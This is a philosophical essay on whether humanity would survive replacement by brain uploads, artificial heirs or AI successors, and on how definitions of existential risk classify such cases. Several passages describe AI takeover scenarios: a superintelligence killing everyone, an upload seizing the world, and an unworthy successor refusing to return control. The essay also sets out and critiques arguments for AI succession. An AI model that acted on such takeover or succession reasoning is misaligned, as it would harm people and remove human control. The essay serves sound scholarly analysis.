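Derek Parfit examined this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers entering the booth, and Parfit seems to have travelled to Mars. In a second version, an improved scanner does not destroy his body, so he can talk to the replica. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. In this version, it seems that he is about to die and that someone like him will go on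 living.

Parfit concluded that we care too much about personal identity. He imagined surgeons putting each half of one person's brain into a different body, so that both resulting people remember the original's life. The original person cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But his relation to each contains everything he would have wanted from survival if only one operation had succeeded. Parfit thought that what matters is this relation, psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character between earlier and later life. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and two later people, and he thought it did not need its normal physical cause.

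If he was right, people in the uploads case have kept what matters about survival, provided that emulations can be conscious. Olson would deny that the people themselves survived. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he argued that each of us is an organism, and that an animal does not go wherever its psychology goes. An emulation of you would then be a new being with false memories of having been you, and the scanner that destroyed your brain would have killed you. This view fits the common belief that you were once a foetus with no memories or character. It also implies that if surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought, into another body, you would stay behind without a cerebrum, which most people find very hard to believe.

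David Chalmers considered a slower procedure in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose engineers replace 1% of someone's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, the whole brain is artificial. The person seems likely to survive each replacement, since people survive losing small amounts of brain tissue even when nothing replaces it. If the person in each month is the same person as in the month before, then the person at the end is the same person as at the beginning.

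Many arguments from small steps fail because small differences add up. A man who loses one hair is not noticeably balder, but he will be bald if he loses enough of them. Identity is different, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who denies that the person survives has to say that replacing some particular 1% was fatal, or that at some stage there was no definite answer. Olson could say either, and could add that the circuits are attached to the animal but are never parts of it, so the animal shrinks and eventually dies.

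Chalmers also pointed out that the procedure could be faster. If a person can survive it over 100 months, it is not obvious why they could not survive it over 100 hours or 100 seconds, yet a very fast replacement looks more like destroying the brain and starting a copy. Gradual replacement may differ because the brain never stops working, and each new part joins a process already under way. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not prove that the faster method kills, since people survive operations in which surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops.

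### Humanity can outlive everyone in it

Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive today, but humanity did not end when the last of them died. Finneron-Burns likewise says that humanity could continue even if different people replaced everyone now alive. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. So humanity might survive uploading even if Olson is right that no person would.

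However, the replacements would continue humanity only if they belonged to it. Human children belong because they descend from humans. An emulation is related differently to the person whose brain it reproduces, because it has one source instead of two parents and begins with an adult's memories. Unlike the emulated mammoths, it may also have no genome, since a brain emulation could reproduce what the genes helped to build without including the genes themselves.

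On a strict biological account of lineage, the uploads would therefore not be human descendants. But they inherit far more from particular people than the artificial heirs do. A pupil learns some of what her teacher knows, whereas an emulation of the teacher also has the teacher's temperament and private memories, and can pass these on, with changes, to further copies. Someone who accepts inheritance through a computer file has good reason to say that the human lineage continues, though by a new kind of reproduction.

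If Parfit's view of survival and Finneron-Burns's view of humanity are both right, everyone could survive by uploading even though humanity would end. These outcomes are compatible because people can outlive a group they belonged to, as nearly all Soviet citizens did when the Soviet Union ended in 1991. But the comparison gives only limited support to her definition, because the Soviet Union's central institutions had dissolved, whereas the uploads could keep their marriages, courts and universities. She would have to say that humanity had ended although almost everything that connected its members was still there.

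### A replacement that takes a thousand years

IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* describes a thought experiment by Torres in which humans slowly evolve into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Nobody in any generation would notice humanity ending. A gradual change from biological to non-biological material could be just as hard to notice.

Suppose each generation for a thousand years replaces slightly more of its tissue with artificial parts than the one before. At first, children are born in the usual way and receive the parts later. After some centuries, they develop from a mixture of cells and devices, and eventually machinery in their parents' bodies builds them from both parents' designs. The last generation has no living cells. The end of humanity could be placed at several points in this process, but none of them is satisfactory.

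| Humanity ends when | What the line costs |
|---|---|
| The last human cell dies | Someone could stop being human overnight without any change in her thoughts, abilities or relationships |
| Nobody could have children with a human of today | The date depends on what fertility clinics can do |
| The last biological brain stops working | The line has a clear point only if consciousness or personal survival requires such a brain |
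| Descent from earlier humans breaks | A gradual change and a sudden scan could produce identical populations, only one of which was human |
| Reason, culture or consciousness disappears | Aliens with no connection to us could count as humanity, while people with the virus could not |

For biological naturalists, the most attractive place to draw the line is the biological brain. If they are right, the thousand-year replacement ends with a population that talks about feelings it does not have. But consciousness might fade over many generations instead of stopping with the last neuron, and people with half their brains replaced might sincerely report that nothing had changed. Nobody could then be sure where the line was, even if crossing it was the most important loss.

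People who define humanity by descent can accept the gradual change, since every child has parents and inherits from them. They have more trouble with the sudden scan. Descent often separates things that are otherwise indistinguishable, as with the po'ouli and its genetic double on another planet. But if the gradual change and the scan produced indistinguishable people living in neighbouring cities, it would be odd for only one city to belong to humanity, because both would have a history connecting them to earlier humans. Those histories would differ mainly in speed and method, which seems too small a difference to decide whether humanity exists.

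One could also refuse to draw a line. Parfit compared questions about identity to questions about a club that stops meeting and, years later, starts again with the same name and rules. Someone who knows everything that happened may still ask whether it is the same club, but there is nothing more to discover. The end of humanity could be like this. During the thousand years, people would become less and less like us, and by the end humanity might be gone without having ended on any particular day.

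Forecasters still need a rule for when to count humanity as extinct. Metaculus excludes emulations, which settles the case of uploads but not of someone who is 90% artificial. A more detailed rule could settle that case too, but we would learn nothing about humanity from it, just as we don't learn from the legal voting age when people become adults.

### Copies that grow apart

Emulations could also diverge from one another. Suppose half of them speed up a thousandfold and delete their childhood memories, while the rest keep their old speed and human habits. After a few centuries, the two groups use different hardware, have no common language and cannot exchange memories. Each group regards itself as humanity and the other as something else.

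Branching is less of a problem for humanity than for personal identity, because a population can divide and still have a single history, while one person cannot be two people. Historians do not usually say that the Roman Empire ended when it was permanently divided in 395. Its western half fell in the fifth century, but its eastern half lasted until 1453. Similarly, humanity could continue as long as either group of emulations did. If both groups changed beyond recognition, the result would resemble phyletic extinction, and descent alone would not make them human.

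Another difficulty is that copying could produce a large population from very few people. Robin Hanson, whose imagined economy Critch and Krueger mention, expects most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. There might be trillions of emulations, but nearly everyone now alive would have none. Emulations have no genes, so the usual estimates of a viable population, which consider genetic diversity, do not apply. But a society made from a few hundred hard workers would lack most of the human range of temperaments and experiences, including many languages and religions. If the copies were then edited to be even more productive, humanity might survive by descent but lose much of what people had hoped to preserve.

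### What the uploads would be

In the uploads case, *Homo sapiens* is demographically extinct, and terminally extinct if nobody ever brings it back. On any view that requires humanity to include beings with minds, humanity has ended too if the emulations are not conscious, even if they preserve a civilisation.

If the emulations are conscious and keep the memories and attachments of a wide range of people, the better answer to Critch and Krueger is that humanity has survived the extinction of its species. This does not require every person to have survived, because humanity has always continued through new people. It also rests on more than the emulations' capacities, since they inherit what they are from particular humans. Someone who thinks bodies are essential can still disagree, but the argument from kinship is too weak to establish that view, and the emulations may well feel that they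 are our kind.

If "humanity" includes our successors, it could survive an event that killed every human being. Torres observes that a superintelligence that killed everyone and took our place might then be guilty of something closer to genocide than to omnicide, the murder of everyone. The same would be true of a destructive scan if Olson is right about what people are. Eight billion people would have died, and those who refused to be scanned would have been right, even though humanity continued.

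## Whether a successor makes up for the loss

How bad an ending would be is a different question from what has ended. A compulsory scan that killed eight billion people might leave humanity in existence and still be the worst crime in history. If people instead had fewer children in each generation and gradually left the Earth to beings with happier lives, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but arguably nothing terrible would have happened. A definition of humanity cannot settle how bad an ending would be, because deciding whether the artificial heirs are part of humanity does not show whether their lives are worth as much as ours.

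A gain can also outweigh a loss without undoing it. A family whose house burns down may buy a better one with the insurance money and be better off overall, but they can't replace the old letters that were in the attic. Similarly, a successor might do enough good to outweigh the end of humanity without replacing what was lost. Much of the disagreement about successors is about whether anything in humanity is irreplaceable, and how much that should count.

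### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks it contains nothing weighty enough to matter. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, they should bring the human race to an end and give its resources to the newcomers. His argument has four premises:

1. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans do.
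2. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them.
3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a fairly low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Nothing about our own species is valuable enough to override this.

Shiller argues that artificial minds could have better lives than humans. He assumes that engineers will be able to give them everything that matters morally in natural minds, including consciousness and the capacity for love, while leaving out ageing, cruelty and arbitrary bias. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so deliberate design could do better. A critic might object that a life without weaknesses would be shallow. Shiller answers that designers could include whichever weaknesses make a life better, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans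 already had exactly the right ones.

This reply works as a claim about what is possible, but people who could design good lives might not do so. Farmers could have bred and kept animals to be content, but mostly they have not. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed on whether the lives of digital minds would be good on balance. Their reasons for pessimism included neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

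Shiller expects that the same land and energy could support more artificial lives than human ones, because even a perfected human would need food and space. At most, this shows that there should be fewer humans. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and machines could collect much of the rest in places where no human could live. Shiller also allows that we might keep small communities of humans for diversity, which makes his conclusion one about population size.

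Shiller could reply that the resources a human uses would do more good elsewhere, however plentiful resources are. But the same reasoning would also require the first successors to make way for a better model as soon as someone designed one. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that we should clear the Earth of all animal life for the same purpose.

Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain. But our policies affect who meets whom and which children they have, so many of the people living in the ruined climate would never have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, we have not made them worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller infers that we have equally good reason to choose the better future even when the alternative is to leave things as they are. Julian Savulescu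 had already argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, and Shiller extends this idea from embryos to machines.

The principle applies only when it requires little sacrifice from us. Shiller addresses one possible sacrifice, loneliness among the last humans, and says they would have their artificial progeny for company. But if people's lives would lose much of their point without human successors, the sacrifice could be great even if everyone was comfortable.

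Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. In the most serious replies, critics argue that we should not treat humanity as a means of producing well-being, to be replaced when a more efficient one appears. They do not try to prove that human lives are better than artificial ones would be.

### Valuing what already exists

Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to increase the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain it. In passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, he bases this value on capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. He also points out that cherishing or protecting a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more of it. In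 Finneron-Burns's example, people who value the Great Sphinx want it to last but do not want a second one.

If Frick is right, Shiller cannot conclude that the heirs should replace us just because they would have more well-being. But other beings could have most of the capacities on Frick's list. Conscious heirs that reasoned, made art and knew their own history would presumably have final value too, and we would have reason to cherish them once they existed. His view would then count against sacrificing either group for the other.

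G. A. Cohen defended a more general version of the idea. Suppose we could destroy something worth five units of value and replace it with something worth ten. A person who only wants to maximise value would make the exchange without regret. Cohen thought we have some reason to keep the particular thing we already have, and that nearly everyone feels this. But a large enough gain could outweigh that reason. Shiller supposes that the gain would be enormous and would last as long as the heirs did, so Cohen's view may explain only why replacement would be sad.

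The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people are attached to. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes one of Scheffler's thought experiments, in which you will live a normal life but know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that most people would be devastated, even though the catastrophe would not hurt them, and that many of their projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless. If he is right, the end of humanity is bad for the living in a way that Shiller does not count.

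Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, develops this into four kinds of reason to care about those who come after us, which Greaves sets out in a review. Much of what we do is worthwhile only if others carry on after us (*interest*). Many of us love humanity (*love*). We value things like friendship, singing and good jokes, which would disappear with humanity (*valuation*). And future people depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them for the value of our activities (*reciprocity*).

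Greaves objects that much of this describes what we care about without showing that we ought to care about it. If we say that we should worry about future generations because we love humanity, someone can still ask why we should love it. She adds that if reasons of interest are merely self-interested, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. She is right that attachment cannot show that a world with humans is better than one without them. But Scheffler may not need to show this, just as a mother can refuse to exchange her son for a happier boy without proving that her son is the better child.

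The attachment may not require human successors. Danaher accepts the thought experiment but argues that our successors need only be human-like, with similar ways of perceiving the world and enough of our values. He thinks artificial offspring might even be a safer choice than children, because disease and infirmity would threaten them less. They would have no use for a cancer cure, but they could read our novels and continue our arguments. His argument concerns the meaning of our own lives, not the benefit to the offspring, and it gives us a reason to create them but not to disappear.

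According to Wallace, the humanity people love is more than a biological species, because it includes the cultural and personal meanings the species has sustained over its history. Uploads would remember and continue much of that history, which may count in their favour. But Wallace also worries about changing human nature too much, since our achievements in art, science and sport depend on our limits. A machine that ran a mile in ten seconds would not impress us as a runner. Uploads could choose to keep simulated versions of our limits, but achievements may not have the same point if those limits can be switched off.

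### Taking the human side

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that loyalty to our species needs no justification from outside human life. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. People who favour humans therefore need to believe only that humans are "more important to us", not that they matter more in the scheme of things.

Critics compare this attitude to racism. Williams answers that when racists had to defend themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character. "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are capable of.

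Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until we are gone. Someone who regards loyalty to the species as a prejudice seems to have no good reason to resist them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" Shiller's heirs are in much the same position as these aliens, except that they would not use force.

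Savulescu has criticised the comparison with racism, and Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu points out that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and never claimed that the difference proved his case. Savulescu also argues that one can value rationality and hate suffering without believing in a cosmic point of view. Grau accepts this, but says that a person who values only such things has no firmer foundation than one who also values humanity.

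This defence of Williams also limits what he can claim. If neither side has a firmer foundation, someone who cares more about happy minds than about human ones is not making a mistake either. Williams shows only that people may take humanity's side, not that they must. Partiality towards humanity also does not entitle us to treat conscious heirs badly. Grau insists that the category "human" can matter morally even if some nonhuman beings have an equal or higher status.

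These views treat different successors differently, even if all the successors are conscious.

| Reason to resist replacement | Descendants who slowly change their material | Uploads | Artificial heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has final value (Frick) | Could preserve it | Could preserve much of it | Would have value of their own, but humanity would still be lost |
| We are attached to humanity and its practices (Scheffler) | Acceptable if they keep the practices | Probably acceptable | Acceptable to Danaher if they are human-like |
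| We may be partial to humans (Williams) | Acceptable while people see them as human | Disputed | Not a replacement |

Uploads are a difficult case for Williams because he describes a loyalty to the species, and uploads would no longer belong to it. But whom people count as "us" tends to depend on their relationships. If half the families on Earth had an uploaded grandmother who still called every week, many people would see her as on their side.

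### A rich world with nobody in it

All of this assumes that the successors have experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society technologically far more advanced than ours, with a booming economy, in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters. He compared it to a Disneyland without children.

Bostrom suggested that competition might produce a world without conscious experience even if nobody chose it. Suppose uploaded minds do most of the work, and those that replace part of themselves with a more efficient standard component earn more. If the efficient components involve no experience, the population could stop being conscious, one component at a time, while economic output rose, so measures of production would not reveal the loss.

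The image is a serious problem for replacement because inventions, population and computing power could all increase while well-being fell to nothing. Shiller's argument would then give us no reason to replace any humans. The heirs might still make beautiful things, and the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Even if Moore was right, unseen beauty would do little to make up for the loss of everyone who could have seen it.

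Some philosophers think a being could have welfare without experience. If it is good for you to get what you want, and an unconscious system can want things, then satisfying its goals might be good for it. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that most survey respondents doubted this, but cautions that their answers engaged little with the philosophical work on the subject. If the minority is right, unconscious successors would have some value. Even so, it is hard to believe that satisfying billions of goals could make up for the loss of love and pleasure if no one felt the satisfaction.

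If we looked only at whether life continued, we could easily miss the loss of welfare. Suppose that life can exist in software but experience cannot. Programs unrelated to earlier life might then flourish for a billion years after the last microbe died. Earth would have life again, but there would have been no welfare since the death of the last animal that could feel anything.

### Whether experience needs living matter

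The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks this separation between software and experience is likely. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) distinguishes intelligence, which is what a system can do, from consciousness, which is whether being that system feels like anything. Seth thinks people expect smarter machines to become conscious partly because humans are both intelligent and conscious and regard themselves as special. People are especially prone to this mistake with language models because they associate fluent speech with a mind.

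He mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. An ordinary computer follows an algorithm, which is defined by the order of its steps, not by how long each one takes. Brains may also depend on precise timing, on electromagnetic fields and on chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. A computer can only approximate these processes. Some biological functions, such as digestion, also require particular materials. If consciousness depends on such processes or materials, even a very detailed brain emulation might lack it.

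Seth proposes that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In his account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and our most basic feelings are part of that regulation. This regulation extends down to the metabolism of individual cells, so the brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between a program and the hardware it runs on. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives the example of neurons interacting with metabolism, which a complete simulation of the brain would have to include.

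Seth does not claim to have proved that conscious machines are impossible. He accepts that life need not be based on carbon, and *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he leaves room for AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". The unrelated programs would not qualify, because the life that matters to Seth involves metabolism and a body to regulate.

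Seth's essay for general readers, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, won a Berggruen Prize in 2025 and brought his argument a wider audience. Gardels (2026) presents the argument in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, but that title is stronger than Seth's claim, which is that consciousness is "more likely" a property of life than of computation.

One functionalist reply, in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, raises an issue similar to the dispute over Langton's third premise. A computer that simulates addition really adds, but one that simulates a hurricane doesn't produce a real hurricane. If experience is like addition in this respect, a simulated brain could really have it. But the comparison doesn't show whether experience is more like addition or a hurricane. A participant in that discussion admits to having seen no compelling argument that consciousness is computational in this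 way.

Chalmers applies gradual replacement to consciousness instead of identity. He imagines chips replacing a woman's neurons one by one while she keeps saying that coffee smells as good as ever. If chips cannot support experience, either her experience vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, or it fades while she sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she stays conscious.

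Seth can object that this assumes a chip could do everything a neuron does. If a neuron's work is inseparable from keeping itself alive, a true replacement would have to be alive too. But a functionalist may need only a chip that affects the surrounding neurons in the same way, including the timing of its signals. If such chips are possible, Seth must say that the woman's experience depends on something that makes no difference to anything she thinks or says. Otherwise, the argument rests on a false premise. Nobody yet knows whether such chips could replace a whole brain.

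Other critics doubt that consciousness depends on anything unique to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. According to *Diverse Intelligence*, it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious beings could be made of, because there are hybrids that combine evolved and engineered parts.

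Seth's argument weakens the case for replacing ourselves, though it does not establish that software cannot feel. In a footnote, Shiller argues that if artificial minds behave as we do because of similar processes, we should think that they have similar experiences. Behaviour is poor evidence here, because machines that learned from human writing could describe the smell of coffee whether or not they had ever smelled anything, so asking our artificial successors whether they were happy would not tell us if Shiller's plan had succeeded.

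### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked them all to consider only computer systems that could have experiences and had a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

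| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create them? | 73% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Will they arrive before AI that can do almost all economically valuable work as well as people? | 27.5% |

The estimates varied a good deal between groups. For 2040, the median was about 50% among the specialists in digital minds and in AI, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven of them. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But many respondents lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might happen first, so their estimates were higher for a future in which civilisation survives.

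If the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. The successors that people could build soonest may therefore not be the ones most likely to be conscious.

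The 90% is the probability that any computer system could be conscious, and none of these figures gives the probability that a particular successor would be. Even if the 90% is right, there is a one in ten chance that no program can ever feel anything, which is a large risk to take with an irreversible step. The same figure also makes it reckless to assume that future AI systems can't suffer.

### Accepting successors, wanting them and killing for them

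People can accept that something will eventually succeed humanity, or even want it to, without thinking that anyone may kill to bring this about. Similarly, a woman may accept that her children will inherit her house, and even look forward to it, without giving them any right to hasten her death.

Shiller wants humanity to have successors, but he rejects force and suicide. He proposes that humanity should end by having artificial children in place of biological ones, or by shrinking in each generation. He does not say that anyone should be stopped from having children, and he allows that we might do nothing wrong by continuing as we are. So humanity would die out only if nearly everyone chose to take part.

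The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. In an interview two years later, he reasoned that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, and suggested that we could think of the successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

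Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, it does not follow that we should welcome it or that it should happen soon. Death is inevitable, and we still try to postpone it. Governments could also partly remedy the lack of a common authority by agreement. None of the four steps involves experience, so they would lead just as easily to Bostrom's empty Disneyland.

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, requires that a successor be worthy, a condition that Sutton's argument lacks. According to Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, he held a symposium on the "worthy successor" in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, and said that researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it to govern in humanity's place. A system that felt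 nothing would presumably not qualify. But the definition is of very little help in recognising a system that does, and people would have to be sure before they handed over control, since an unworthy successor might not give it back.

Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionism" and warns that their supporters can sound reassuring. Someone who says that we must avoid human extinction may count posthumans as human, and so may not mind if our species disappears. The warning is useful, but Torres treats very different people as allies. Torres quotes Shiller's call to engineer our extinction without mentioning that he rules out force. Torres includes Sam Altman because he signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, though that is a plan for himself, not for the species. Torres also quotes Google's co-founder Larry Page as saying that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step"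 in cosmic evolution, but those words come from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of Page's argument.

The article's claim that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley relies on a few such quotations and on the impressions of the technologist Jaron Lanier, who says many AI workers he meets think it would be good to wipe people out. This is evidence that some people hold the view, but not of how many do.

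Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offered an explanation for the appeal of AI succession in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). People who help build AI while fearing it could destroy humanity are under strain. Ideas that make replacement seem noble or inevitable relieve that strain, so we should expect them to spread whether or not they are true. This does not refute Shiller or Sutton, because a comforting argument can still be sound, and one could explain our attachment to humanity in a similar way. But it gives people in the industry good reason to be suspicious of arguments that excuse their work.

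We can plan for successors without wanting them to replace us. Lavazza and Vilaça, for example, propose heirs only as a last resort. Someone could think such heirs are much better than nothing and still devote almost all available resources to keeping humans alive.

Killing people to make room for successors is much harder to defend. Shiller's principle does not support it, because being killed is not a small sacrifice. Torres quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. The conditions matter, because Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that nobody should build superintelligence now, since he expects it to kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind. Even if the conditions held, people have a claim not to be killed, and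 beings who do not yet exist have no comparable claim to be created.

People who want conscious successors have no need to hurry either. If humans and artificial minds lived alongside each other for a few centuries, scientists would have time to find out whether the artificial minds felt anything and whether their lives were good. If humans let themselves die out first and their successors turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Waiting would lose some of the extra well-being that Shiller hopes for, but only a very small share if the successors were going to last for millions of years.

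## How definitions of existential risk treat successors

Anyone who estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe has to decide whether a world inhabited only by successors would count as one. Philosophers have revised the definition several times since 2002, and most of the revisions affect how it classifies uploads, artificial successors or new species.

### Intelligent life from Earth

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He named four kinds of catastrophe. A *bang* is a sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, people survive but never become posthuman, meaning they never gain abilities far beyond those of present humans. In a *shriek*, a posthuman world comes about but contains only a small part of what was possible and desirable.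 In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

By this definition, people never being able to become more than they are now would be a catastrophe, but everyone uploading themselves would not necessarily be one. Bostrom does list as a danger an upload that makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else, takes over the world and stops other people from uploading. He counts this as a shriek because one egoist's preferences would shape the whole future, not because the egoist runs on a computer.

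The phrase "intelligent life" is hard to apply when the danger is itself intelligent. One of Bostrom's bangs is a superintelligence that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills everyone. The superintelligence came from Earth and still exists, so if a machine can be alive, intelligent life has survived and the event is not a bang. It would fit better among the shrieks, where Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence.

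Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restricted the definition to premature extinction, because a civilisation that fulfils much of its potential and then dies with the universe has succeeded. He used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, since the biological concept of a species may not capture what we have reason to value. People might be much better off after changing themselves so much that they could no longer have children with us. Permanently preventing such changes could itself be a catastrophe.

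The 2013 paper also covers machines that replace us but have no experiences. Bostrom calls this a *flawed realisation*, in which humanity reaches its full technological powers but permanently fails to create most of the value it could have. On this classification, being replaced by such machines is an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

"Earth-originating" remains ambiguous. Bostrom treats humanity as extinct even if a new intelligent species later evolves on Earth. That species would also be intelligent and from Earth, so his conclusion holds only if the phrase refers to one continuous population, much as Life with a capital L refers to one family of organisms. The unrelated programs raise the same difficulty, because if they evolved intelligence after a billion years, they would have originated on Earth but inherited nothing from us.

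Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that Ord left out extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings that we know of who respond to moral reasons, and he counts any new moral agents we bring into existence as part of humanity. This partly removes the ambiguity, because a species that evolved after us would not be something we had brought into existence. It also makes the test moral agency rather than intelligence, so the solar-system calculator would fail if it could not weigh moral reasons, however clever it was.

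### Good extinctions and bad ones

In the 2015 IEET article, Torres tested two definitions against opposite kinds of case. One defines an existential catastrophe as simply the end of *Homo sapiens*, which would make slow evolution into a wiser and kinder species a catastrophe. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

Bostrom's broader definition avoids that problem but excludes some bad extinctions. Suppose someone uploads a religious extremist, and the upload copies itself into a large population that becomes superintelligent. The copies exterminate humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Under this definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, because Earth-originating intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential.

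Bostrom could reply that a universe full of one extremist's copies would not be a desirable development, so this is another shriek. But we can change the example so that the copies become tolerant and varied after the massacre. He would then have to accept that the massacre was not an existential catastrophe, or revise his definition to take account of the people who died.

Torres tentatively defines an existential catastrophe as a global and lasting disaster for the present population or any future population that we care about. This definition handles both problems, but its second part depends on who "we" are. Sutton would be proud of AI successors and Williams would take humanity's side, so they could disagree about whether a peaceful handover to AI was an existential catastrophe even if they agreed on all the facts.

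Torres also complains that "intelligent life" and "potential" are vague, and asks whether surviving chimpanzees would count as intelligent life. Bostrom had already answered this in a note to the 2013 paper, which defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The complaint about "potential" is harder to answer, because someone who thinks people lived best as hunter-gatherers would regard Bostrom's technological maturity as a failure, and no further facts would settle the disagreement.

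### Adding sentience

Greaves begins with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only an early extinction can matter to our decisions. Second, a species or machine that replaced us might have intelligence and a high degree of sentience, the properties she thinks make humans special.

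She therefore tries "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", then drops "on Earth" because our descendants might live just as well on other planets. She also wants our extinction to count even if an unrelated alien civilisation survives. Her improved candidate is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The word "sentient" changes how successors without conscious experience are classified. Bostrom's scheme counts a world left to them as a flawed realisation, while this definition counts it as an extinction. Both treat that world as an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who adds up all existential risks gets the same total either way.

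Greaves mentions an exception in a footnote, where a non-sentient AI takes over and humans die out, but the AI then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, because what ultimately matters is that many such beings exist throughout the long future. Lavazza and Vilaça hoped that their silicon successors might do something similar.

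The exception shows how hard it is to define a catastrophe by listing who must survive. In the footnote's case, intelligent and sentient life dies out and later begins again. If the AI made creatures that were blissful but not intelligent, such life would never return, yet the future might still contain a lot of happiness. Greaves could add these creatures to the list, but someone could then imagine another exception.

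### Measuring what is lost

Greaves's other reason to look beyond extinction is that a permanent world dictatorship, or a nuclear war that left a few survivors farming at subsistence level for the rest of history, could be almost as bad. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition covers every kind of successor, because uploads and heirs count for whatever their lives are worth.

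But nobody could be sure at the time that such a catastrophe had happened, because that would depend on the rest of history. The definition might also apply to trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes which people are later born, and one of them might become a dictator whose regime never ends.

Greaves's answer is to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

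V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

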